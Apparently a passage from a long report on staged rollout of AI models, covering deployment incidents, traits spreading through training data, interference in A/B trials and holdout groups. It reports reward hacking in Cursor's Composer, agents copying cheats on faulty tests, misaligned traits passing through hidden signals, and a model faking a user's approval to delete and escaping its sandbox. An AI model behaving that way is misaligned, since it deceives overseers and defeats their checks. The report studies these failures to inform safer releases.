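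Starting on July 27, staff copied the new code onto a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The missed server caused no visible harm until August 1, when orders arrived with the flag set. Seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which kept buying and selling because it received no signal to stop. Knight made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders.

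Between about 8:01 a.m. and the opening of the market at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not set these up as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, but nobody at Knight had the job of reading the messages. Knight's failure is much easier to fix than OpenAI's, because a company can route such messages to an engineer who has the authority to stop the release.

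The attempted rollback made things worse. As losses mounted, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Incoming orders still had the flag set, so Power Peg started on those servers too. Removing the most recent change is usually a sensible first response, but the old code was safe only while the flag kept its old meaning. The same thing could happen to a chatbot if a developer restored the old weights but kept a system prompt written for the new ones, creating a variant that nobody had tested. A rollback therefore has to restore the complete variant, and a developer can rehearse it before the canary begins.

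Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013) and had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed software and controlled risk. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have found the missed server.

Automated systems can also have this type of accident. In October 2025, two of Amazon's programs were updating the addresses for DynamoDB, a database service, in one region. According to Amazon's report, quoted in Willison (2025), one program had fallen far behind and replaced the newest plan with a much older one. The other program, which was deleting old plans, then deleted this one, leaving the service with no addresses. Checking whether the plan was in use would have prevented the deletion, and a developer who automatically deletes old model versions needs a similar check.

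### Common features and missing cases

| Incident | Share exposed | Duration | How it came to light | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's routing error, 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% at worst | 30 days until the first fix | Users' complaints | Continuous evaluations on production systems |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning, 2026 | Sessions resumed after more than an hour | 15 days | Users' complaints | More staff on the public build |
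| Grok, May 2025 | Unknown | About a day | Users' posts | Published prompts and stricter review |
| Grok, July 2025 | Unknown | 16 hours | Users' posts | Old instructions removed |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes until withdrawal, days to repair | Crashed computers | Staged release of files |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | All regions | 40 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes | Engineers, within two minutes | Gradual copying of data, feature flags |
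| Cloudflare, 2025 | The whole network | About three hours until the main fix | Automated test, within three minutes | Checks on internal files, more off switches |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | One server of eight, then all eight | 45 minutes | Staff watching trading positions | Independent review of controls |

The companies dealt with crashes within hours, while the two faults that made Claude less capable lasted for weeks. Grok's faults lasted longer than the crashes but not as long as Claude's, probably because its answers were public and shocking. Claude's faults are the better guide to how long a fault can last in a chatbot whose conversations are private and whose mistakes are plausible. In both cases, Anthropic depended on complaints from users who could recognize bad work. Programmers often can, because faulty code fails to run, but someone who asks for medical advice may not be able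 to.

In several of these cases, the company had a careful release process for what it considered the product and a faster one for what it considered data or settings. CrowdStrike stressed that the file that crashed millions of computers "is not code or a kernel driver". Google released its code in stages, but not its policy changes. For a language model, changes to system prompts, tool descriptions, routing rules and stored memories are likely to go through the faster process, so a developer who stages only changes to the weights will miss them.

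These incidents don't show how often staged rollout fails. Companies have to explain outages that affect their customers, but they have little reason to describe a bad release that a canary stopped after ten minutes. The public reads about only some of the bad releases that get through, so the published cases would look much the same whether canaries caught 95 of every 100 or 50. CloudKitchens is rare in having reported how many releases it blocked, but its count does not include the bad releases that got through.

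The published cases are also a skewed sample of failures. Anthropic appears twice partly because it publishes unusually detailed reports, and unnoticed faults cannot appear. The cases are therefore more useful for identifying how a stage can fail than for estimating how often each kind of failure happens. A developer could supply the missing figure by publishing how many candidates its canary releases stopped and how many faulty ones got through over the same period.

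## When training on the experimental version spreads its faults

Even a candidate that fails its trial usually does some things better than the baseline, and the developer will want to keep those improvements. The safest way is for people to read the results and redesign the baseline themselves. If the candidate finished more tasks because it checked which file the user meant before editing, an engineer can add that instruction to the baseline's prompt. The engineer may have misread the results, but the only thing added to the baseline is a sentence that anyone can inspect.

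A developer can also merge the change it tested, such as a new reward signal. This is riskier because a change can behave differently when combined with others, as happened in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Still, the developer knows what it merged and can remove it.

The candidate's faults are most at risk of spreading when its answers, or people's ratings of them, become training data. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the baseline on the candidate's 100,000 best-rated answers. The training reinforces whatever made users like those answers, along with the candidate's other habits, including ones nobody has noticed. Ratings also introduce users' weaknesses, such as the liking for flattery that affected GPT-4o.

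### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless fault that spread this way. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

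The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found it concentrated among users who had chosen Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy reply therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average reply without it.

Nerdy's system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explained part of this. To find the rest of the explanation, OpenAI used Codex to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher.

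Training applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of goblins became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. If mentions had tripled from 1 in 100 Nerdy replies to 3 in 100, they would also have roughly tripled in other replies, from a much lower starting point. The same weights produce both kinds of reply, and reinforcement learning does not confine what a model learns to the prompts used when it was rewarded.

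OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can then spread the habit further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the answers that the model writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

Because of this reuse, a habit can outlast the reward that created it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before anyone found the cause of the habit, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Employees noticed the habit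 as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added a prompt instruction to suppress it.

The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the wider spread is good but indirect. OpenAI does not describe the clearest test, which would have been a training run without that reward but otherwise unchanged. It is also hard to tell how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from its fine-tuning examples and how much from its own reinforcement learning.

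### Why a habit can grow when nobody rewards it

A reward doesn't have to target a habit to make it more common. It is enough that answers with the habit tend to score higher for some other reason. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a habit that people can recognize in the answer itself, the equation is

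change in the habit's frequency = Cov(ω, s)

where s is 1 if an answer shows the habit and 0 if it doesn't, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the habit gain probability on average.

Suppose 10% of answers mention a goblin. One training step makes each of those answers 18% more likely and each of the others 2% less likely. The covariance is 0.018, so the share rises to 11.8%. If every later step favored goblin answers by the same ratio, the share would reach about 42% after ten steps.

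The researchers tested the equation on a small model that answered arithmetic questions, each with a hint from the user. They rewarded only correct answers, but in some runs the hints were usually right, so answers that agreed with the user were often rewarded. The equation closely predicted how much the model's tendency to follow wrong hints changed during training.

A developer could use the same idea before training to check whether the answers a reward favors show an unwanted habit more often than other answers do. OpenAI's audit ran this check for mentions of goblins, but only after training. The check works only for habits someone has thought to score. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

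### Passing on a trait through lists of numbers

A word search can find mentions of goblins in training data, but a model can also pass on a trait through data in which nobody can see it, as *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed. The researchers gave one copy of a model, the teacher, a trait, for instance by telling it in a system prompt to love owls. The teacher then wrote lists of numbers, and a filter removed every answer that contained anything else. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on those lists and asked it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

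When GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favorite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), which announced the study's publication in *Nature*.

Harmful traits passed on in the same way. Students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In a more realistic test, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems. The researchers kept only reasoning that led to correct answers and seemed aligned, but the student still became misaligned. They could not reliably find signs of the traits in the data, either by reading samples or by having language models search it.

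Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher. The idea is easiest to see with a squared-error loss. Let d be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in output. A training step that reduces this difference moves the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJd. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

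d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

which is never negative. So imitation pulls the student in the direction the teacher moved, whatever the outputs are about. If the student started from different weights, it has a different J and this guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem covers only a single tiny training step and doesn't show how strongly any particular trait will transfer. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas the owl teacher in the best-known experiment got its trait from a prompt. A candidate with new weights therefore fits the theorem better than that experiment. The baseline and the candidate are often two forks of one model, which is the riskiest case.

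A preference for owls is not much like the faults that worry developers most. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complex traits, again with teachers and students derived from the same model. One teacher cheated at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the trait.

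Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names, although the student's training data contained neither names nor French. In both experiments, the effect was strongest when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens as well as the text it wrote. A developer has these probabilities for its own candidate, though outsiders often can't get them.

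### Transfer between different models

In the original experiments, a student model based on Qwen2.5 did not pick up a preference from numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano. Some transfer did occur between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved version of a model's weights. Two models with different names can therefore be similar enough for one to pass a preference to the other.

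Later work found weaker transfer between models with less in common. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small teacher models to favor an animal. They then trained student models to imitate numbers the teachers generated, using many combinations of training settings. They counted the runs in which the student became more likely to name the animal than every control student, whose teachers had no preference.

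| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
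| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but it makes a very large difference. The largest increases came from searches over thousands of runs, so they don't show how large the increase usually is.

Preferences pass between different models more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. The LessWrong post *subliminal learning across models* reports that preferences passed from one model family to others through everyday answers, even after keyword filters and a language model had removed every answer that seemed to hint at them. Some readers objected to calling this subliminal, because the remaining text still contained faint associations with the subject. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) cites later work in which people and language models could often identify the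 preference from such data. A better filter might therefore help with ordinary text, although it could not help with numbers.

A trait can even pass between models through scores alone. Developers often use a language model as a judge, with its scores as the reward in training, and a developer might use the candidate for this. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a small student model wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge with a favorite animal scored each list. The student never saw anything the judge wrote. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference shifted toward the judge's animal, compared with a student whose judge preferred a different animal.

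The effects were small. A typical shift changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and it often had no measurable effect on the student's answers. But when the researchers used judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these tendencies reached the students' answers. They detected no transfer from judges built on another model family.

### Cursor's training loop on live users

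Cursor, which makes a code editor with an AI agent, deliberately trains each version of its programming model, Composer, on users' reactions to the version before. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Engineers collect billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turn the reactions into rewards, and update all the model's weights. They test the result on a set of evaluations and deploy it if they find no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several checkpoints a day.

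Using new data quickly helps training because the data come from the model that engineers are updating or one very close to it. Training on an older version's answers makes it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps. Real users also react in ways that are hard to simulate.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delay fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are close to the user reactions that Cursor trains on, so they are weaker evidence about faults that users don't notice.

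The loop produced at least two kinds of reward hacking. One arose because engineers originally threw out any training example with an invalid tool call. On tasks Composer was likely to fail, an invalid call avoided the penalty that a genuine attempt usually earned, so training made invalid calls more common. The engineers fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

The other hack was harder to recognize because it resembled good behavior. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer was not penalized for code it had not written, so it began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward did not limit them, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if engineers had not seen the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward.

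Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacks more likely but also easier to catch, because users trying to finish their work will object to a model that cheats. This argument is reasonable for broken tool calls, but much weaker for flattery or for code that appears to work but has a security hole.

Five hours is also a short time to judge a checkpoint, and small increases in harm compound quickly when releases are this frequent. If each release made some harm 1% more common, that harm could grow by about 40% in a week. Cursor therefore has particular reason to compare new checkpoints with a fixed older one.

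### Remedies for inherited faults

The obvious first step is to remove the reward that favored the fault. Kim and Choi provide direct evidence that this can work. In two of their settings, the transfer disappeared when they removed only the part of the scores on which the two judges differed. Cursor also stabilized Composer's rate of editing by correcting the reward. OpenAI removed the reward that favored goblins, but its account gives no figures for a model trained from the start without it. Removing a reward stops it from strengthening a habit, but does not erase the habit from weights or stored examples that already contain it.

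To deal with the examples, OpenAI filtered out training data that contained creature words. Filtering is practical when a fault has a recognizable form, but someone still has to check for innocent cases, since OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs were innocent. The number experiments are strong evidence that filtering can fail when the fault has no visible form. In reinforcement learning, throwing out bad examples can even encourage the behavior they show, as it did with Composer's broken tool calls.

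A developer could instead use the candidate's answers to train a model with a different base. The experimental evidence for this defense is strongest when traits are hidden in numbers, where it greatly reduces transfer but does not always prevent it. It offers much less protection when the fault is in the meaning of the text, since any model can learn to write about goblins from examples that mention them. It also does not help a developer improve its existing baseline. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier evidence that rewording the prompts and mixing data from several teachers can reduce transfer. It proposes judging such defenses by both how much useful ability the student gains and how much of the trait it inherits, because a defense that blocks both is of no use.

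Retraining from a checkpoint saved before the fault appeared removes whatever the later weights had learned, but it helps only if the new training data are clean too. The students in Cloud and colleagues' experiments started as clean copies of the original model and still acquired the traits. Developers therefore need to know which variant wrote each training example. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version of the study published in *Nature*, recommends that safety evaluations examine the origins of models and data as well as behavior.

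Feng and colleagues found that more restricted training carried over more of a teacher model's fault. They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats. The student named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time when training could change all the weights freely, and 87% of the time when training was limited to a very restricted kind of change, known as a rank-1 adapter. Penalties for moving too far from the original weights also strengthened transfer, as did more examples. Adapters of this kind are a common way to fine-tune a model with little compute, so a developer could easily choose the riskier method believing it was safer.

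Some defenses target a particular trait. In inoculation prompting, developers insert an instruction requesting the unwanted behavior into the training examples, so that the model links the behavior to the instruction and is less likely to show it when the instruction is absent. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, limit how far training can move the model's internal activity in a direction associated with the trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) criticizes existing preventive methods for requiring the developer to know what the trait is.

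For unknown traits, the developer has to compare versions after the merge, for example with model diffing. Such comparisons revealed the goblins, but only after the habit had reached users. They can also miss a fault that appears only under certain conditions. A comparison that used only men's names would have missed the French-speaking habit, and one that left out the Nerdy prompt would have missed most of the goblins in GPT-5.4. The developer should therefore test under every personality and system prompt it offers, including those it did not use in training.

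The experiments on subliminal learning also suggest a control for this comparison. The developer can train a second copy of the baseline on the same prompts as the merged version, but with the baseline's own answers instead of the candidate's. A change that appears in both copies probably comes from the extra training itself, while a change that appears only in the merged version probably comes from the candidate's answers.

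## Whether a small trial predicts what happens at full scale

An operator who gives the candidate to 1% of users usually treats the result as a forecast for the other 99%. That forecast relies on the no-interference assumption, that one user's outcome does not depend on which version other people have. The assumption fails if the candidate affects people who use the baseline, which can happen even if nobody trains on its output.

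Let W_i be 1 if user i has the candidate and 0 if not, and let Y_i be that user's outcome, such as the number of errors in the user's work. In principle Y_i could depend on everybody's version. The assumption is that only the user's own version matters:

Y_i(W₁, W₂, …, W_n) = Y_i(W_i)

Karrer, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Network experimentation at scale*, write the effect of a full release as

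τ = μ(1) − μ(0)

where μ(1) is the average outcome if everyone has the candidate and μ(0) the average if nobody does. A trial measures something else, the difference between two groups while a small share of people have the candidate. The two quantities are equal if the assumption holds.

A simple model shows how they can differ. Let S_i be the share of a user's colleagues who have the candidate, and suppose that

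Y_i = c + aW_i + bS_i

Suppose the candidate adds one subtle error a month to its user's own documents (a = 1). Anyone whose colleagues all use the candidate also receives two extra errors a month in those colleagues' documents (b = 2). In a randomized trial, people in both groups have about the same share of colleagues with the candidate, so b cancels out and the trial shows one extra error per user, while a full release would cause three. Expanding the trial from 1% to 50% of users doesn't change its result, because errors from colleagues rise about equally in both groups.

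Min, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured such a gap in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*. They tested changes that encouraged people to share videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. Shares rose by 7.8% when they assigned the changes to individual users, and by 26.6% when they assigned them to whole groups of users who often interact. They attribute the difference to people who receive a video and send one back.

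Interference can also exaggerate an effect. In an Airbnb test of different fees, a guest who found one listing too expensive could book a similar one from the other group, which would lower bookings in the first group and raise them in the second. Holtz (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, estimated that interference accounted for 32.6% of the apparent effect.

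*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an employee with an AI tool who shares templates with colleagues who don't have it. The colleagues do better work, so the tool looks less useful than it is. A template with a security flaw would spread the same way, and the flaw would count against both versions.

A small trial can underestimate the risk from attackers even if users never share anything with each other. Suppose 1,000 people are trying to get past a model's safety training, and each has a 0.1% chance per week of finding a prompt that works. In a 1% trial, about ten of them have the candidate version, so the chance that at least one succeeds in a given week is about 1%. After a full release it is 63%, and once someone posts a working prompt online, everyone can use it. Attackers also have more reason to work on a version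 that most people use. A trial is therefore a poor measure of this risk, and developers have to estimate it by paying people to attack the candidate before release.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Agents can interfere with each other when they read each other's work. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 preregistered experiments on about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that just returns the answer the test expects. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

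When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions. Among those that had seen a cheat marked as accepted, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

That contrast probably overstates the effect, because teams in which somebody cheated may have had problems that made cheating easier. Vaid avoided this in another experiment by planting cheats in the record. When agents could see one accepted cheat, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86%. The share rose from 17% to 58% for Terra, another GPT-5.6 model, and from 44% to 96% for Luna. Luna's starting rate was probably high because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions included that statement, and 4 of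 68 did when it was left out.

Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the code cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and showed every agent the code of six neighbors. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, against 2% of the rest. The share of agents cheating grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

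None of these experiments mixed a candidate with its own baseline, but they suggest what could happen if the two worked in one code repository. Suppose agents work in teams of ten, the candidate always cheats successfully, and the baseline behaves like GPT-4.1, cheating 9% of the time normally and 86% of the time after seeing a cheat. The operator assigns each agent at random. Ignoring any further spread among baseline agents, the results would be:

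| Share of agents with the candidate | Baseline agents with a candidate teammate | Baseline agents that cheat | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 16% | 84 points |
| 10% | 61% | 56% | 44 points |
| 50% | Nearly all | 86% | 14 points |

The true gap between using only the candidate and only the baseline is 91 points. As the ramp proceeds, the candidate looks more and more normal because the control group gets worse. An operator could notice this by keeping some teams entirely on the baseline. Rolling back the candidate would not remove its accepted cheats from the repository. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%.

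The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a developer has to test its own pair of versions.

The experiments also don't show how often cheating would start in real work, since every task had an impossible test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. They don't show a lasting change in the models either, because the weights stayed fixed, unlike those of models that inherit traits through training. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule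 on their second problem.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes misbehavior spreading among agents that used a shared message board. It cautions that the board's own influence is unclear, because the agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Assigning whole groups

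The usual remedy for interference is cluster assignment, in which everyone in a team, company or region gets the same version. For agents, the cluster should include everything that writes to the same workspace.

Karrer and colleagues describe a case at Facebook, where designers had replaced a row of emojis under users' Stories with a single button. Tests that assigned users individually showed a change in how viewers replied but no effect on the people who posted the stories, because each of them heard from viewers in both groups. When Facebook instead gave the same version to whole clusters of users who often interacted, the number of active creators who received any feedback fell by 1.2%. Only about 40% of interactions took place within a cluster, so the real effect was probably larger.

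Clusters cost sample size because people in the same group tend to have similar outcomes, just as one user's messages do. The correction is the same: divide the number of users by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of users per group and ρ the correlation between their outcomes. For a developer with 200,000 users and a correlation of 0.05, this gives:

| Unit of assignment | Number of units | Equivalent independent users |
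|---|---|---|
| One user | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Team of 10 | 20,000 | 138,000 |
| Company of 200 | 1,000 | 18,300 |
| Region of 20,000 | 10 | 200 |

Detecting a rise in some harm from 2% to 2.5% of users, with the same power and significance level as before, takes about 13,800 independent users per version. A trial that assigns individuals therefore needs 14% of the developer's users. A trial that assigns companies needs about 151,000 users per version, or 302,000 in total, which is more than the developer has. Recruiting bigger companies would barely help, since at this correlation even a company of 10,000 provides no more information than 20 independent users. The correlation is usually lower in large groups, so a trial that assigns regions needs fewer users than the table suggests, but ten regions are still too few for a reliable comparison.

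Analysts can recover some precision by adjusting for how each group behaved before the trial. Min and colleagues reduced the variance of one measure of user retention by 94% this way, which improves precision about as much as using 16 times as many groups. The adjustment will help much less with rare harms, because most groups have few earlier cases to adjust for.

Whether clusters are worth using depends on how much interference there is, which the developer may not know in advance. *Cluster Randomized Designs for One-Sided Bipartite Experiments* (2022) points out that if everyone in the past data had the old version, the data can show how noisy a clustered trial will be, but not how much bias it will remove. Facebook therefore runs clustered and individual assignment side by side by default. If the results clearly differ, people are affecting each other.

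### Effects that appear or fade with time

A short trial can also mislead because of novelty effects, which are responses to something new that fade as people get used to it. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which Microsoft replaced a button for Outlook.com on its msn.com page with one for the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, then the gain shrank day after day. People had apparently been clicking because they expected to reach Outlook, and Microsoft stopped the test early.

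Other effects grow as people learn what a product can do. Li notes that users who avoid a task because the old model did it badly may not try it with the new one, so a short trial can miss the improvement. A short trial could miss a safety problem for the same reason. If the candidate helps with something dangerous that the baseline refused, the people who want that help may take weeks to discover it.

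Some analysts discard the first few days of data to avoid novelty effects. Li warns that with chatbots, this removes the period when the two groups' requests are most alike, before users adapt to the model they have.

The reliability of short trials is easier to judge for websites than for chatbots. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most industry tests last two weeks or less, and the specialists largely agreed that effects seldom change direction later. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

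The exceptions include changes to content quality. Facebook turned off some of its filters against clickbait and low-quality advertising pages for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users, but after two years it was less active. Flattery in a chatbot could plausibly follow this pattern, pleasing people at first and reducing their trust later. The Netflix figure also measures business results, which could miss harm because a harmful chatbot could keep its users for years.

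A short trial can underestimate an effect even if the effect never changes direction. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, only about 28% of the final effect is visible on day 14.

Harm to users' relationships and mental health may also build slowly. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them completed a second survey about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, partly through less contact with other people. The study is weak evidence that companionship use caused the lower well-being, because most users did not complete the second survey and nobody had assigned them to use the service.

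Randomized trials avoid the second problem but are shorter. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and measured emotional dependence and problematic use. So a trial can measure such outcomes directly, though four weeks may still be too short. Earlier results in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) differ. In one study, people felt less drawn to a chatbot over three weeks, while in another, active users became more attached over five weeks but not more dependent.

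*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google isolates what users have learned. Google ran tests for about three months and then gave both groups the same version, so any remaining difference had to come from the earlier exposure. People who had seen poor advertisements became less willing to click on later ones, and Google went on to halve the number of advertisements on phones. A chatbot developer could similarly return both groups to the baseline and check whether people who had used the candidate now relied on the chatbot more.

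### Long-run holdout groups

That method delays the full release by months. The developer can instead release the candidate to nearly everyone and keep a small random holdout group on the baseline, so the comparison can continue. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe holdouts at LinkedIn that included about 5% of users and usually lasted more than a month.

Facebook has run a much longer holdout. Since 2013 it has shown almost no ads to a random group of users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) studied this group in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, when it made up 0.5% of users. Users who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than the holdout group, but wanted about as much money to give it up for a month ($31.04, compared with $31.95 for the holdout group). Measuring time spent would therefore have led to a different conclusion from asking users what the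 service was worth to them. A chatbot holdout likewise needs direct measures of harm as well as usage figures.

The required size depends on the harm. Suppose 1% of people become emotionally dependent on the baseline within six months, and the candidate raises this to 1.2%. Because almost everyone else has the candidate, nearly all the statistical noise comes from the holdout, which needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002² ≈ 19,400

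people. That is about 0.02% of a service with 100 million users, but a service with 200,000 would have to hold back more than a tenth of them.

The developer also has to keep the old model running and apply every security fix to both versions. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* warns that a single team can contaminate the test by forgetting to exclude the holdout group from a change. These burdens make long tests rare. During the period studied in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023), WeChat's search service ran only two long-term tests of a single change. Xu and colleagues advise running a holdout only when the team knows what it wants to learn, because many end without anyone learning anything.

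Frequent releases make holdouts harder to interpret. If a developer replaces its model every two months, a group that stays on the old one for a year misses six releases. A difference at the end would show that something in those releases had changed users' behavior, but not which release was responsible. Starting a new year-long holdout at each release would help identify it, but the developer would then be serving six old models alongside the current one.

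## Who is given the experimental version, and under what rules

To learn how people react to an experimental version, a developer can assign it to random users without telling them, ask for volunteers, give it to employees, or offer it to vetted partners. This choice determines who suffers if the version is bad and how well the results apply to everyone else.

### Random users, volunteers, employees and partners

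Random assignment gives the most representative evidence, because the people in the trial resemble those who will get the full release. But they take on the risk of the experimental version without knowing it. Usually they have agreed only to general terms of service, often long before that version existed.

Volunteers know that they are using something unfinished, and they can leave. The alpha phase that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o rollback would work this way. But volunteers tend to be keen and experienced. Suppose 2% of all users are prone to emotional dependence but only 0.5% of volunteers are, and the candidate makes one in ten of those prone users dependent. A trial with 10,000 random users would produce about 20 cases, and one with 10,000 volunteers about five. Randomly giving half the volunteers the baseline makes the comparison fair, but only for the kind of person who volunteers.

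A company can monitor its employees' use of an experimental version much more closely than its customers' use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes automated monitoring of the company's internal traffic, which includes real work and test runs. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, the model got around a restriction to finish a task. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model made up a quotation in which the user approved it. Employees can also report faults directly to the people who can fix them. However, their work differs from customers' work, and they may find it hard to refuse a tool that their employer wants tested.

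Outside partners find problems that the developer's own tests miss. One partner caught Fable 5.1 exploiting a flaw to read files outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The partner then found that the previous version, Fable 5, had used the same exploit. Without that second check, the behavior could have looked like a regression.

| Who gets the candidate | Who bears the risk | How representative the evidence is | Consent |
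|---|---|---|---|
| Random users | Those users | Very, if the trial is large enough | General terms of service |
| Volunteers | People who accepted the risk | Skewed toward keen users | Specific, and easy to withdraw |
| Employees | Staff and the company's own systems | Limited to the company's kind of work | Informed, but given to an employer |
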